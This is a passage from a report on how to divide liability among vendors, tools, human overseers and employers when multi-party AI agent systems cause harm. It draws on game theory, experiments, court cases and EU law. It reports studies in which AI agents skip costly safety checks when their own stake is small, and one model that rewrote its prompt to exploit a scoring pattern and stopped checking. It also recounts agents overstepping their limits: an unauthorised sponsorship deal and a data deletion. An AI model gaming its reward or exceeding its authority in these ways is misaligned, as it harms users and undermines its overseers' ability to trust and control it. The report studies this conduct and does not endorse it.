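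Better information is a more practical solution. *Efficient Liability Rules for Multi-Party Accidents with Moral Hazard* treats accidents with unobservable care and no punitive damages as the same kind of team problem. It finds that the circumstances of an accident can help if one party's carelessness makes them more likely than another's does, and that even imperfect monitoring can restore efficiency. For AI agents, sealed logs and re-runs could provide this monitoring. Besides helping people investigate accidents, they could help prevent them, because a company that expects its carelessness to show up in the log has a reason to be careful.

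#### Choices that cost nothing to make

Exact division causes no such trouble if good conduct has no private cost. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of firms in which a disruption forces one firm to cancel a contract. The firm affected must then cancel one of its own, and so on down the chain. Each firm chooses which contract to cancel, and all choices are equally easy. If each firm's share of the total loss is fixed in advance, the firms choose the chain of cancellations with the smallest total loss.

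Suppose an agent has to abandon one of two tasks. Dropping the first causes a direct loss of 11 and no later loss. Dropping the second causes a direct loss of 10 and another 40 in later steps. If the agent's principal pays only for the direct loss, it does better when the agent drops the second task, even though the total loss is then 50. If the principal pays any fixed share of the total loss, even 10 per cent, it does better when the agent drops the first.

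But a 10 per cent share would not be enough if the work of finding the better option cost the principal 5, because avoiding a loss of 39 would save the principal only 3.9. Holmstrom's problem would then return. Fixed shares also make companies pay when they had nothing to do with the chosen chain. Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that, for some networks, no rule based only on the losses that occurred can both lead to the cheapest chain and spare these companies. Their rule therefore suits companies that agree in advance to share losses, but not an authority that has to justify each charge by what a party did.

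### Whether AI agents respond to their shares

These arguments assume that parties respond to costs. A principal usually will, and language-model agents may also face such incentives directly, for instance if their instructions include a score to maximise. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this assumption with a text game in which an agent could answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to learn about a hidden danger in another agent's case. A warning about the danger was worth 1 to the team.

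Malenfant isolated the agent's choice of whether to find the danger by fixing the other agent's behaviour and varying the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gave up 0.45 in total to find the danger. Finding it always left the team better off, but it left the agent better off only if the agent's share was above 0.45.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed its private interest almost exactly. It never paid to find the danger when its share of the responsibility was just below the break-even point, and always did when its share was just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open model, paid in none of 405 decisions just below that point and in 404 of 405 just above it. Both would therefore neglect useful checks under a rule that gave them too small a share.

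Other models more often helped at their own expense. Claude Fable 5 paid to find the danger in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so would leave it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent. Both interpreted the payoffs correctly, and some of their explanations put the other agent's safety first. However, a developer could not rely on this, because when Fable 5 played the full game, without a scripted partner, its rate of checking fell from 56 per cent with no fee to zero with a fee of 0.40.

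Malenfant also let models rewrite their own prompts to raise their scores. One model, Muse Spark 1.1, raised its success rate from 22 to 100 per cent, while its rate of checking fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. It relied on a pattern in which the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. Rewarding the team's result had led the model to stop checking, and the original scores would not have revealed this.

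His remedy compares each check with the best the agents could have done without it, and gives credit only if the check helped under every possible version of the hidden danger. It is similar to the marginal rule but stricter. After training with his remedy, Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 kept checking and succeeded whether or not the pattern was present.

### Paying more after doing better

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can satisfy full allocation, symmetry, the null-party condition and performance monotonicity together, even if the authority using it sees everything. Performance monotonicity requires that a party never get a larger share of the blame for performing better while the others act as before.

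The proof uses a game with two agents, whose figures are multiplied by 60 here to represent payments. Both agents let through a bad payment of 120 that either could have stopped. They contributed equally, so each is held responsible for 60. If the first agent instead sends 66 at once, in a way that the second cannot stop, and holds back the rest, the loss falls to 66. The second agent could not have prevented any of that loss, so the first must be held responsible for all 66, which is more than the 60 it was assigned when the loss was larger.

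The Shapley value has the other three properties, so it cannot have performance monotonicity. The marginal rule has performance monotonicity but not full allocation. In this example, it charges the first agent 120 before the change and 66 after. The Aumann–Shapley rule failed similarly in the other direction when it lowered a careless payment agent's charge because the agent had become faster.

#### Two experiments

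Triantafyllou and colleagues tested for this effect in a simulation in which two agents steered one vehicle across a grid with dangerous squares. The first agent chose the moves but sometimes misjudged the dangers. The second could override it for a small penalty. The researchers trained the second agent on models of the first that varied in accuracy, and it performed best when its model was accurate. The marginal rule also assigned it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value assigned it less blame with some less accurate models, so it could have reduced its blame by performing worse.

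In another simulation, four agents moved along a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each step, the team gained a point if enough agents were on the lower level and lost a point otherwise. All four stayed on the upper level. The researchers varied how many agents needed to move down for the team to gain a point. When one was enough, the total blame assigned by the marginal rule exceeded the loss. When two were needed, no agent could have prevented the loss alone, so the marginal rule assigned no blame.

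#### Average participation

As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called average participation. For every group of parties, the analyst calculates how much harm the group could have prevented together, and divides that amount equally among the members that contribute to the harm in at least some combination. A party's share is the sum of its portions, divided by the number of possible groups. In the payment example, there are seven groups:

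| Group | Harm it could have prevented | Agent | Tool | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 120 | 120 | – | – |
| Tool | 60 | – | 60 | – |
| Approver | 90 | – | – | 90 |
| Agent and tool | 120 | 60 | 60 | – |
| Agent and approver | 120 | 60 | – | 60 |
| Tool and approver | 105 | – | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| All three | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average over the seven groups | 105 | 40 | 30.4 | 34.6 |

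The shares add up to 105, so the victim bears the remaining 15. The rule never assigns more than the total loss, but it can assign much less. In the graph simulation, the total it assigned shrank as success required more agents to move.

In return, a party that performs better never gets a larger share as long as the same parties still contribute to the harm. This guarantee does not apply to the proof's example, where the second agent stops contributing. The first agent's share still falls from 60 to 44, because the rule leaves 22 of the remaining 66 unassigned.

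Average participation still does not make the agent careful in the payment example, because its share of 40 is well below the 70 that prevention would cost. The tool's vendor would update its records, since doing so would cost 30 and save it 30.4, and the total cost would be 90. That is better than the 120 under the Shapley value, but only by luck. If the update cost 31, the vendor would not make it and the total would again be 120. A rule that never penalises improvement can therefore still reward it too little to make prevention worthwhile.

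### Why the results are compatible

Holmstrom's theorem and the impossibility result from Triantafyllou and colleagues seem to rule out what Lando and Schweizer prove possible. The three results make different assumptions about what the authority knows:

| Result | What the authority knows | What the rule must do | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmstrom | Only the total | Divide it exactly and make efficient effort an equilibrium | No |
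| Triantafyllou and colleagues | What each party did and could have done | Have all four properties | No |
| Lando and Schweizer | What each party did, and the efficient level of care | Compensate the victim fully and have only efficient equilibria | Yes |

An authority that knows who was careful can use the same loss to deter everyone. In the river example, a court that sees only the dead fish has to divide a bill of 70 between two firms, which is too little to deter both. If the court can see who polluted, each firm expects to pay the full 70 when it is the only polluter, which is enough to deter both.

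The conflict with the impossibility result disappears because Lando and Schweizer set a weaker requirement. Triantafyllou and colleagues require the shares to respond correctly to every improvement, however small, while Lando and Schweizer require only that parties have no reason to stop short of the required care. A partial improvement may raise what a negligent party owes from 60 to 66, but the party can reduce it to zero by taking the required care. This matters to a developer who uses the shares to train agents in small steps, since an agent may never reach the required care if the first step towards it brings a penalty.

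The authority needs the most information under a negligence rule. In the payment example, it has to know all three costs of prevention and the harm table to see that the agent should act. Under the marginal rule, it doesn't need to know the costs, because each party can compare its own cost with its charge. Marginal charges may therefore be the safer choice if the authority knows little about prevention but can re-run the system and has somewhere to send the surplus. They still require the authority to see each party's conduct.

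### A party that cannot pay

Even the right rule fails if the party that should act can't pay for the harm. Suppose the expected harm of 120 thousand euros in the payment example comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing 12 million, and the agent's principal has only 5 million. Under the negligence rule, the principal would lose all 5 million in an accident, so its expected payment is 50 thousand. Prevention costs 70 thousand, so a principal that considers only its own costs won't pay for it. The victim then bears the remaining 70 thousand of expected harm.

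The authority could also require the approver to take care. If both were careless, the approver's principal would owe the 7 million that the agent's principal couldn't pay, an expected cost of 70 thousand. Scrutiny costs only 50 thousand, so the approver would be careful. The total cost would fall from 120 thousand to 80 thousand, which is still 10 thousand more than if the agent's principal had been able to pay. The rule would also shift the work of prevention from the company that built the agent to the people who supervise it.

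Another option is to make sure that the money exists before the agent starts work. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes certification for agents that act on behalf of users, suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond first. In the payment example, prevention would be worthwhile only if the agent's principal stood to lose more than 7 million in an accident, while fully compensating the victim would take 12 million.

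A bond and an insurance policy of the same size have different effects on care. Under a bond, the principal pays for harm with its own money, whereas under a policy the insurer pays. If the premium is the same for careful and careless agents, a fully insured principal gains nothing by spending 70 thousand on prevention. Insurance preserves the incentive to take care only if the insurer can check how careful the agent is and set the premium accordingly, or if the policy leaves enough of the loss with the principal.

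## Setting the share of a human overseer

Harm rarely starts with the human overseer. In the payment example, a careless approver does no damage as long as the agent checks its invoices. The approver is at fault for failing to stop a bad payment that others prepared, so the approver's share should depend on what fraction of such payments careful oversight would have stopped. The figures so far are based on a fraction of three in four.

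### What careful oversight could have caught

Suppose that a careful approver would stop only one bad payment in four, perhaps because the approval screen doesn't show the bank details used for earlier payments. The expected harm with all three parties at fault is still 120. But it is now 45 instead of 15 if only the agent is at fault, and 90 instead of 30 if the agent and the tool are. The approver's marginal charge falls from 90 to 30, and the Shapley share falls from 37.5 to 12.5:

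| Bad payments a careful approver would stop | Agent's Shapley share | Tool's Shapley share | Approver's Shapley share | Approver's marginal charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 20 | 50 | 120 |
| Three quarters | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 90 |
| One quarter | 80 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 30 |
| None | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The approver's Shapley share is always 50 times the catch rate, the proportion of bad payments that careful scrutiny would stop. This is the average of what the approver's carelessness adds across all the possible orders. It adds nothing in half of them, where the approver comes before the agent. It adds 60 times the catch rate in one sixth, where only the agent comes before the approver, and 120 times the catch rate in the remaining third, where the approver comes last.

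Lowering the approver's catch rate from three quarters to one quarter takes 25 points off the approver's share and adds 20 to the agent's and 5 to the tool's, so the parties have a reason to argue about the rate. The best evidence comes from test payments with known errors, if the company mixes them with real payments and the approver checks them at the usual pace and on the usual screen. Asking an expert to find the error in the one invoice that went wrong would overstate the catch rate, because the expert already knows there is an error.

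One person often oversees several agents. Suppose ten agents each independently cause a tenth of the losses, and their approver checks no payments but could have caught three quarters of the bad ones. The approver then bears 37.5 per cent of the responsibility for the harm and each agent bears 6.25 per cent. The approver's share is six times each agent's, although every loss began with an agent. In practice, nobody can check ten agents' payments as thoroughly as one agent's. If the approver could have caught only 20 per cent of the bad payments, the approver's share falls to 10 per cent and each agent's rises to 9 per cent.

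### Evidence from finance

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) expresses expected loss as the product of three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average size of the harm. The second factor corresponds to the proportion of bad payments that get past the approver. A company can reduce this factor by detecting failures sooner or making the system easier to override, even if the AI model fails just as often.

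*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* applies the same formula to 203 finance incidents from 1998 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. A failure was 5.76 times as likely to lead to harm in a highly automated system as in one that people supervised (95 per cent interval 1.53 to 8.37). If supervision explained the whole difference, it would stop 83 per cent of the failures that would otherwise do harm (interval 35 to 88 per cent). The approver's Shapley share in the payment example could then be from 17 to 44.

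Even this wide range understates the uncertainty. The study sorted incidents by keywords, and firms may automate different kinds of work than they supervise. Failures that a reviewer caught at once may never reach an incident database, which would make supervision look less effective than it is. The study is reasonable evidence that oversight prevents harm in finance, but it can't provide the catch rate for a particular approver.

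Some overseers can only limit a harm that has already begun. In August 2012, new software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped the software. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better oversight, including a halt within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. Their figure assumes a 15 per cent chance that a failure would still do harm. At the average rate of loss, five minutes of trading would have cost about $49 million.

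On the simpler estimate, an overseer who had a clear alarm after five minutes and ignored it could have saved about $391 million, while one whose first alarm came after 40 minutes could have saved at most $49 million. The harm table for such a case should use the loss still to come when the overseer could first have acted.

### Who answers for the lost capacity

A low catch rate may be the employer's doing. Suppose that a careful approver with a reasonable workload would stop three bad payments in four, but the employer assigns so many invoices that even a careful approver would stop only one in four. The approver then checks nothing at all. There are several ways to divide the harm of 120:

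| Treatment of the workload | Agent | Tool | Approver | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the approver as if the workload were reasonable | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 | – |
| Take the workload as given | 80 | 27.5 | 12.5 | – |
| Add the employer as a fourth party | 67.5 | 25 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Group the employer with the approver (Owen value) | 60 | 22.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Group them and always count the employer's fault first | 60 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

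The first method holds the approver responsible for failing to make checks that the workload made impossible. Taking the workload as given is fairer to the approver, but it shifts responsibility for the employer's staffing decision to the agent and the tool, whose vendors had no say in it.

Adding the employer as a party requires a reference behaviour for it, which here is setting a reasonable workload. The employer's share is only 7.5 because its fault and the approver's are partly redundant. Once the approver has stopped checking, the number of invoices makes no difference. The vendors together still bear 10 more than they would if the employer had set a reasonable workload.

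Grouping solves the vendors' problem. If the employer is the principal for the approver's work, the two belong in one group and together owe 37.5 regardless of the workload, so a company can't reduce what it owes by overloading its staff.

The 37.5 must still be split between the employer and the approver. The Owen value averages over both orders of the two faults, but the employer set the workload before the approver opened the first invoice. Counting the employer's fault first charges the employer 25 for the lost capacity and the approver 12.5 for not applying the scrutiny that was still possible. If the approver had been careful, the expected harm would have been 90, and the approver would owe nothing while the employer would still owe 25. This is probably the best of the five divisions when the employer chose the workload. The same method works for a company that designed a confusing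 approval screen.

Holding the employer responsible also fits ordinary judgement. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others, and more still to those who knew what effect they might have. An employer whose records show that approvers spend three seconds on each invoice would find it hard to claim ignorance.

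### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. In the payment example, an approver who could have stopped one bad payment in four, but has to pay as if they could have stopped three in four, pays 25 too much.

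Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a health insurance dispute over how much control human reviewers had. In 2023, families of deceased patients filed a class action against UnitedHealth, an American insurer. They allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew of a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

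The reviewers' responsibility for wrong denials depends on how often they could have recognised and reversed them. Records of how often they overruled the algorithm would help estimate this, as would tests with cases where its recommendation was known to be wrong. If careful reviewers with the same time and information would rarely have overruled it, their formal authority is a poor reason to assign them much of the responsibility.

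Srivastava and Sah's measure of automation accounts for this gap between formal authority and real control. They score a system on who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect failures, and use the highest of the three scores. A system therefore counts as fully automated if nobody can detect a failure in time, even if a person approves every action.

Killoran and Park are more worried about institutions that blame the algorithm and so draw attention away from the people who designed and deployed it. They propose treating public blame of AI as a clue to what went wrong. For example, the complaint "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the design has taken authority away from people. If an overseer makes this complaint, an investigator has good reason to measure the catch rate before assigning a share.

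One formal rule creates a crumple zone by definition. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* assigns an error to the human if the AI asked for help with the case, even if a human working alone would have made the same error. Comparing the human's conduct with careful oversight would assign them no responsibility for such an error, because care would not have prevented it. Under the rule, designers can also shift responsibility for all unavoidable errors to the human by having the system ask for help with every case, which leaves the human less time for each one.

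### How people assign cause and blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on how people judge a human and an AI that cause harm together. Participants in Britain and the United States read a short story in which money was lost because someone hacked bank accounts. They rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. The table gives the average blame in two of the experiments:

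| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the human ordered the hacking, participants blamed the human nearly twice as much as the AI, although both seemed almost equally necessary for the loss. Participants rated the likelihood of the loss at 24 without the human and 22 without the AI. A rule that works only from a harm table would therefore give them about the same share. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse. A human who carried out the same order received a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for the AI.

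In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had skipped security tests, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants blamed the user less than in the original story, which had no developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. People therefore seem to shift some blame from the user to the developer, even when the user has failed to supervise the AI.

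Describing the AI as two components had a similar effect. In the last experiment, a language model made the plan and a separate tool carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the human's blame rating fell from 50 to 28, although the human's actions were the same. The Shapley value also reduces the other side's share when an analyst splits a vendor's product into two necessary parts, so intuition would not settle how many parties to count.

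These results are only indirect evidence about overseers, because all five experiments used variations on one crime and the human never had the job of approving an action that the AI had proposed. But Saxena and colleagues (2026) found in *Responsibility in multi-agent sequential decision-making* that formal measures do not consistently track human judgement, so if a company adopts one of the rules in a contract, a jury might divide the same harm differently.

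### A jury's division between driver and maker

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered both a human overseer and the maker of the system he was supposed to watch. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

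In August 2025, the jury put Tesla's responsibility at 33 per cent (Phoenix 凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026), leaving 67 per cent for McGee. Tesla's part of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

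Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for what a distracted driver did. The jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make him inattentive. On that view, Tesla resembles the employer who overloads an approver, because both make an overseer less able to stop the harm.

The jury's split of 67 per cent to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla fits more than one account of the crash. If an attentive driver or a better-designed system would each have prevented it, the ordinary Shapley value assigns half to each party, so the jury in effect gave the driver twice Tesla's weight for misconduct. But the ordinary Shapley value produces the same split without that extra weight if an equally careless driver would have had a one-in-three chance of crashing even with a better system.

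Punitive damages make up most of what Tesla owes. Its 33 per cent share of the loss of about $129 million is $42.6 million in compensation, and the driver's share would be about $86 million. With punitive damages, Tesla owes almost twice the entire loss. The jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, as overseer, but still gave Tesla, as designer, a strong financial reason to change the system.

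The award could still change on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber filed a brief in July asking the court to vacate the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to do the same, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million but leave the jury's division of responsibility unchanged.

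### Whether overseers need a stake

The argument for giving overseers a stake is that scrutiny takes effort, and a person with nothing to lose may stop making that effort. In the payment example, scrutiny costs 50. While the other parties are careless, it prevents a harm of 90 if it catches three quarters of bad payments, which justifies the cost, but only 30 if it catches a quarter, which does not. The break-even catch rate is about 42 per cent. Below that, a larger penalty would not make scrutiny worthwhile, and the company would do better to change the approver's job or repair the agent.

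The Shapley share is too small to motivate the approver to scrutinize at any realistic catch rate, since it reaches 50 only if the approver would catch everything. The unscaled marginal charge is large enough whenever scrutiny is worthwhile.

The opposing argument is that blaming overseers shields designers. When shares must add up to the harm, an error in the overseer's share also changes what others owe, and the effects can be large. Suppose the true catch rate is a quarter and the employer did nothing wrong. The agent's principal then faces a Shapley share of 80. Making the agent careful would cost only 70, so the principal pays for the repair and the harm falls to zero. If a court wrongly assumes a catch rate of three quarters, the agent's share is only 60 and its principal leaves the fault in place. Nobody else takes care either, so the total cost is 120 instead of 70.

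Charging an employer for lost capacity is fairer to the approver but does not restore the designer's incentive. The agent's share is again 60, because the employer now pays what the designer would otherwise have paid. A negligence rule that requires the agent to take care avoids this problem. So does the unscaled marginal rule, if the parties reach its best equilibrium.

Both arguments apply more strongly to companies than to individual employees. An approver who risks a personal penalty for every bad payment, but none for delaying a good one, has a reason to hold up anything doubtful. Approvers also usually cannot hire more staff or redesign the screen. The employer can do both, so it should normally pay the overseer's share. It can still give approvers a personal reason to look carefully by rewarding them for finding the errors it plants to measure the catch rate.

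## Turning shares into payments, repairs and retraining

Agents and tools have no money, so a principal has to pay each one's share. With Shapley shares in the payment example, the agent's vendor would pay 60 thousand euros, the lookup tool's provider 22.5 thousand and the approver's employer 37.5 thousand. Someone first has to identify the company responsible for each component, which is hard when agents choose other agents at run time. Anita Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. She also wants a standard way to verify an agent's identity, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody can trace the agents in it to a company.

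### How control and foreseeability change a share

Control can move a share from one principal to another. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes a manufacturer liable for defective components that it built into its product or let others connect to it. The component's maker is liable too, unless the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. Under that approach, a vendor that built the lookup tool into its payment agent would be responsible for both shares, a total of 82.5. A deployer can also take the vendor's place, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer.

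Responsibility for a tool is less clear when an agent finds the tool for itself. Under the directive, it depends on whether the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. Srinivasan points out that the American rules on component parts assume someone chose the parts in advance.

A party's share can be removed if it could not have foreseen the harm. Suppose a court excuses the tool's provider because it could not have foreseen that anyone would send money relying on its records. The victim can bear the provider's share of 22.5, or the analyst can treat the outdated details as part of the background and divide the whole 120 between the agent and the approver. Given the outdated details, the agent's fault alone causes 30 of harm, the approver's alone causes none, and both together cause 120. The Shapley value then assigns 75 to the agent and 45 to the approver, so the agent's vendor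 pays 15 more than if the provider had not been excused, and the approver's employer pays 7.5 more.

### Collecting from one party and settling with the rest

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party. The victim doesn't need to know the shares and can choose the defendant that is easiest to find and most able to pay. The party that paid then claims contributions from the others, and an allocation rule determines how much each owes. In the payment example, if an outside victim collected 120 from the agent's vendor, the vendor could claim 22.5 from the tool's provider and 37.5 from the approver's employer.

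The main effect is to move the risk of insolvency away from the victim. If the tool's provider is bankrupt, the vendor can recover only 37.5 and ends up paying 82.5, unless the approver's employer has to help cover the gap. Under several liability, where each party owes only its own share, the victim would lose the provider's share of 22.5.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the European Union's directive makes them jointly and severally liable, and no contract can limit what they owe the victim. A company can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, although the victim's own fault can reduce it. A company that has paid may seek contributions from the other liable companies under national law. The directive doesn't say how to calculate those contributions, which leaves room for any of the rules compared here.

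### The law in December 2026

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so with less than four months left.

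The directive would not cover either of this report's main cases. It compensates only natural persons, for death or injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. A company that paid the wrong account could not claim under it, nor could a company like PocketOS that lost its customers' business data. Such companies have to rely on their contracts and on national liability law.

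For the people it does cover, the directive shifts the disadvantage of a missing log from the claimant to the defendant. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, and sealed logs and re-runs would help it do so.

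The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and allow effective human oversight, and requires their providers to report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026, postponed these requirements. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the act's Annex III, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not on that list, so the companies involved would have to agree among themselves on logging.

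A third European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI, so victims sue under existing law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for these are still forming. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

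States differ on joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the full compensation from any one liable defendant. Florida has largely abolished it in negligence cases, so in the Autopilot case Tesla owed only its 33 per cent share of the $129 million in compensation.

### Cartel damages as a precedent

Under a 2014 European directive on competition law, a customer overcharged by a cartel can sue any member for the whole loss. The members must then reimburse one another according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused", but the directive gives no formula for calculating it. Under American federal antitrust law, a member that has paid cannot make the others contribute.

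Napel and Welter (2021), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, argue that "relative responsibility" should be measured with the Shapley value. Their equivalent of the harm table lists, for each group of firms, the overcharge that would have resulted if only that group had colluded while the rest competed. A firm's share depends on how much its participation raised the price.

A firm's share of responsibility can differ a lot from its share of sales. In one example, two firms are close rivals and the third competes only weakly with them. The two rivals each bear about 35 per cent of the responsibility for an overcharge on the third firm's product, and the third firm bears about 30 per cent. Much of the increase comes from the end of competition between the two rivals, and the third firm would have raised its price somewhat even outside the cartel.

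Napel and Welter also used simulated markets to test simpler formulas, which divide the damages equally or by sales, revenues or profits. The formula closest to the Shapley shares varied with the kind of market, and none was reliable. Companies that connect AI agents may want to divide losses by fees or number of calls, but these figures are just as loosely related to the harm each company's fault adds.

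The cartel rule is a precedent for asking courts to divide a loss by causal responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that they would use the Shapley value, as Napel and Welter propose. Napel and Welter also quote a practitioner who considers the necessary data "exceedingly difficult or downright impossible to obtain" in almost all real cases. Investigators of AI systems have an advantage here because they can often re-run the system with some faults corrected, which is impossible with a market.

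### Two proposals for AI agents

Two papers from 2026 propose methods designed for AI agents. One calculates shares of responsibility, and the other uses existing legal doctrines to decide who is liable.

#### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, first list which party developed, deployed or maintains each component. They measure a party's causal contribution by how much the probability of harm would fall without its relevant decisions. If the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, its contribution counts as zero. They divide responsibility in proportion to the remaining contributions and assign any part not given to individual parties to an "institutional layer", the bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification or compensation schemes.

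The tensor is a table with three dimensions: the party, the harm and the type of responsibility, such as legal, professional or ethical. Weights agreed before deployment combine the types into one share for each party. This makes disagreements about values visible, but somebody still has to fill in the entries by judgement.

The causal part is the marginal rule, so it has the same weakness. The two interchangeable agents each have a contribution of zero, so the institutional layer would be responsible for the whole harm and both vendors would pay nothing. The paper's rule against evading responsibility doesn't help, because it only prevents contributions above zero from being ignored.

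Hu and colleagues also trained monitors to predict from the first part of a run whether an agent would fail. In runs on a web-navigation benchmark, one warning sign was a badly aimed search query, with an estimated failure risk of 51 per cent. The paper attributes this to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not specified where it should look. Such a monitor could stop a run before it does damage, but predicting a failure doesn't show that it would have been prevented if the developer had acted differently.

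#### Liability based on the interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, asks at what point an agent departed from what its user had authorised. The answer depends on four questions about the harmful step, all of which a court could check in a log:

- Did a person set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
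- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible act, without confirmation?

If the agent was pursuing the user's objective by means it chose, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the methods used. Liability then moves towards whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits. If the agent pursued its own objective instead, Yao compares it to an employee who has abandoned the job, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect. When a professional relies on an AI system's advice, the division of liability depends on whether the system showed its sources and its uncertainty.

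In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship served his goal, but a request for meetings doesn't authorise a commitment of that size, so the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable for failing to include a spending cap or confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts would bear some of the fault.

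The PocketOS deletion fits the same category, because the agent chose it as a means to its user's objective and nobody confirmed it. Under Yao's method, a court would therefore look first at the companies that built the agent and the interface, and then at whether Crane had knowingly granted such broad access. The method doesn't set how much each company should pay. A court could use it to decide which parties are liable and what conduct to expect of them, and then divide the loss with one of the allocation rules.

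Yao would count an incomplete log against whoever controlled the logging, because the company most likely to be liable often holds the main evidence. Yao acknowledges that nobody has compared the proposal with court decisions, that users may click through confirmation requests out of habit, and that chains of several agents will make the logs harder to interpret.

### A contract for the payment example

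Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the shares before anything goes wrong. Suppose the agent's vendor, the tool's provider and the paying company, which employs the approver, sign this clause:

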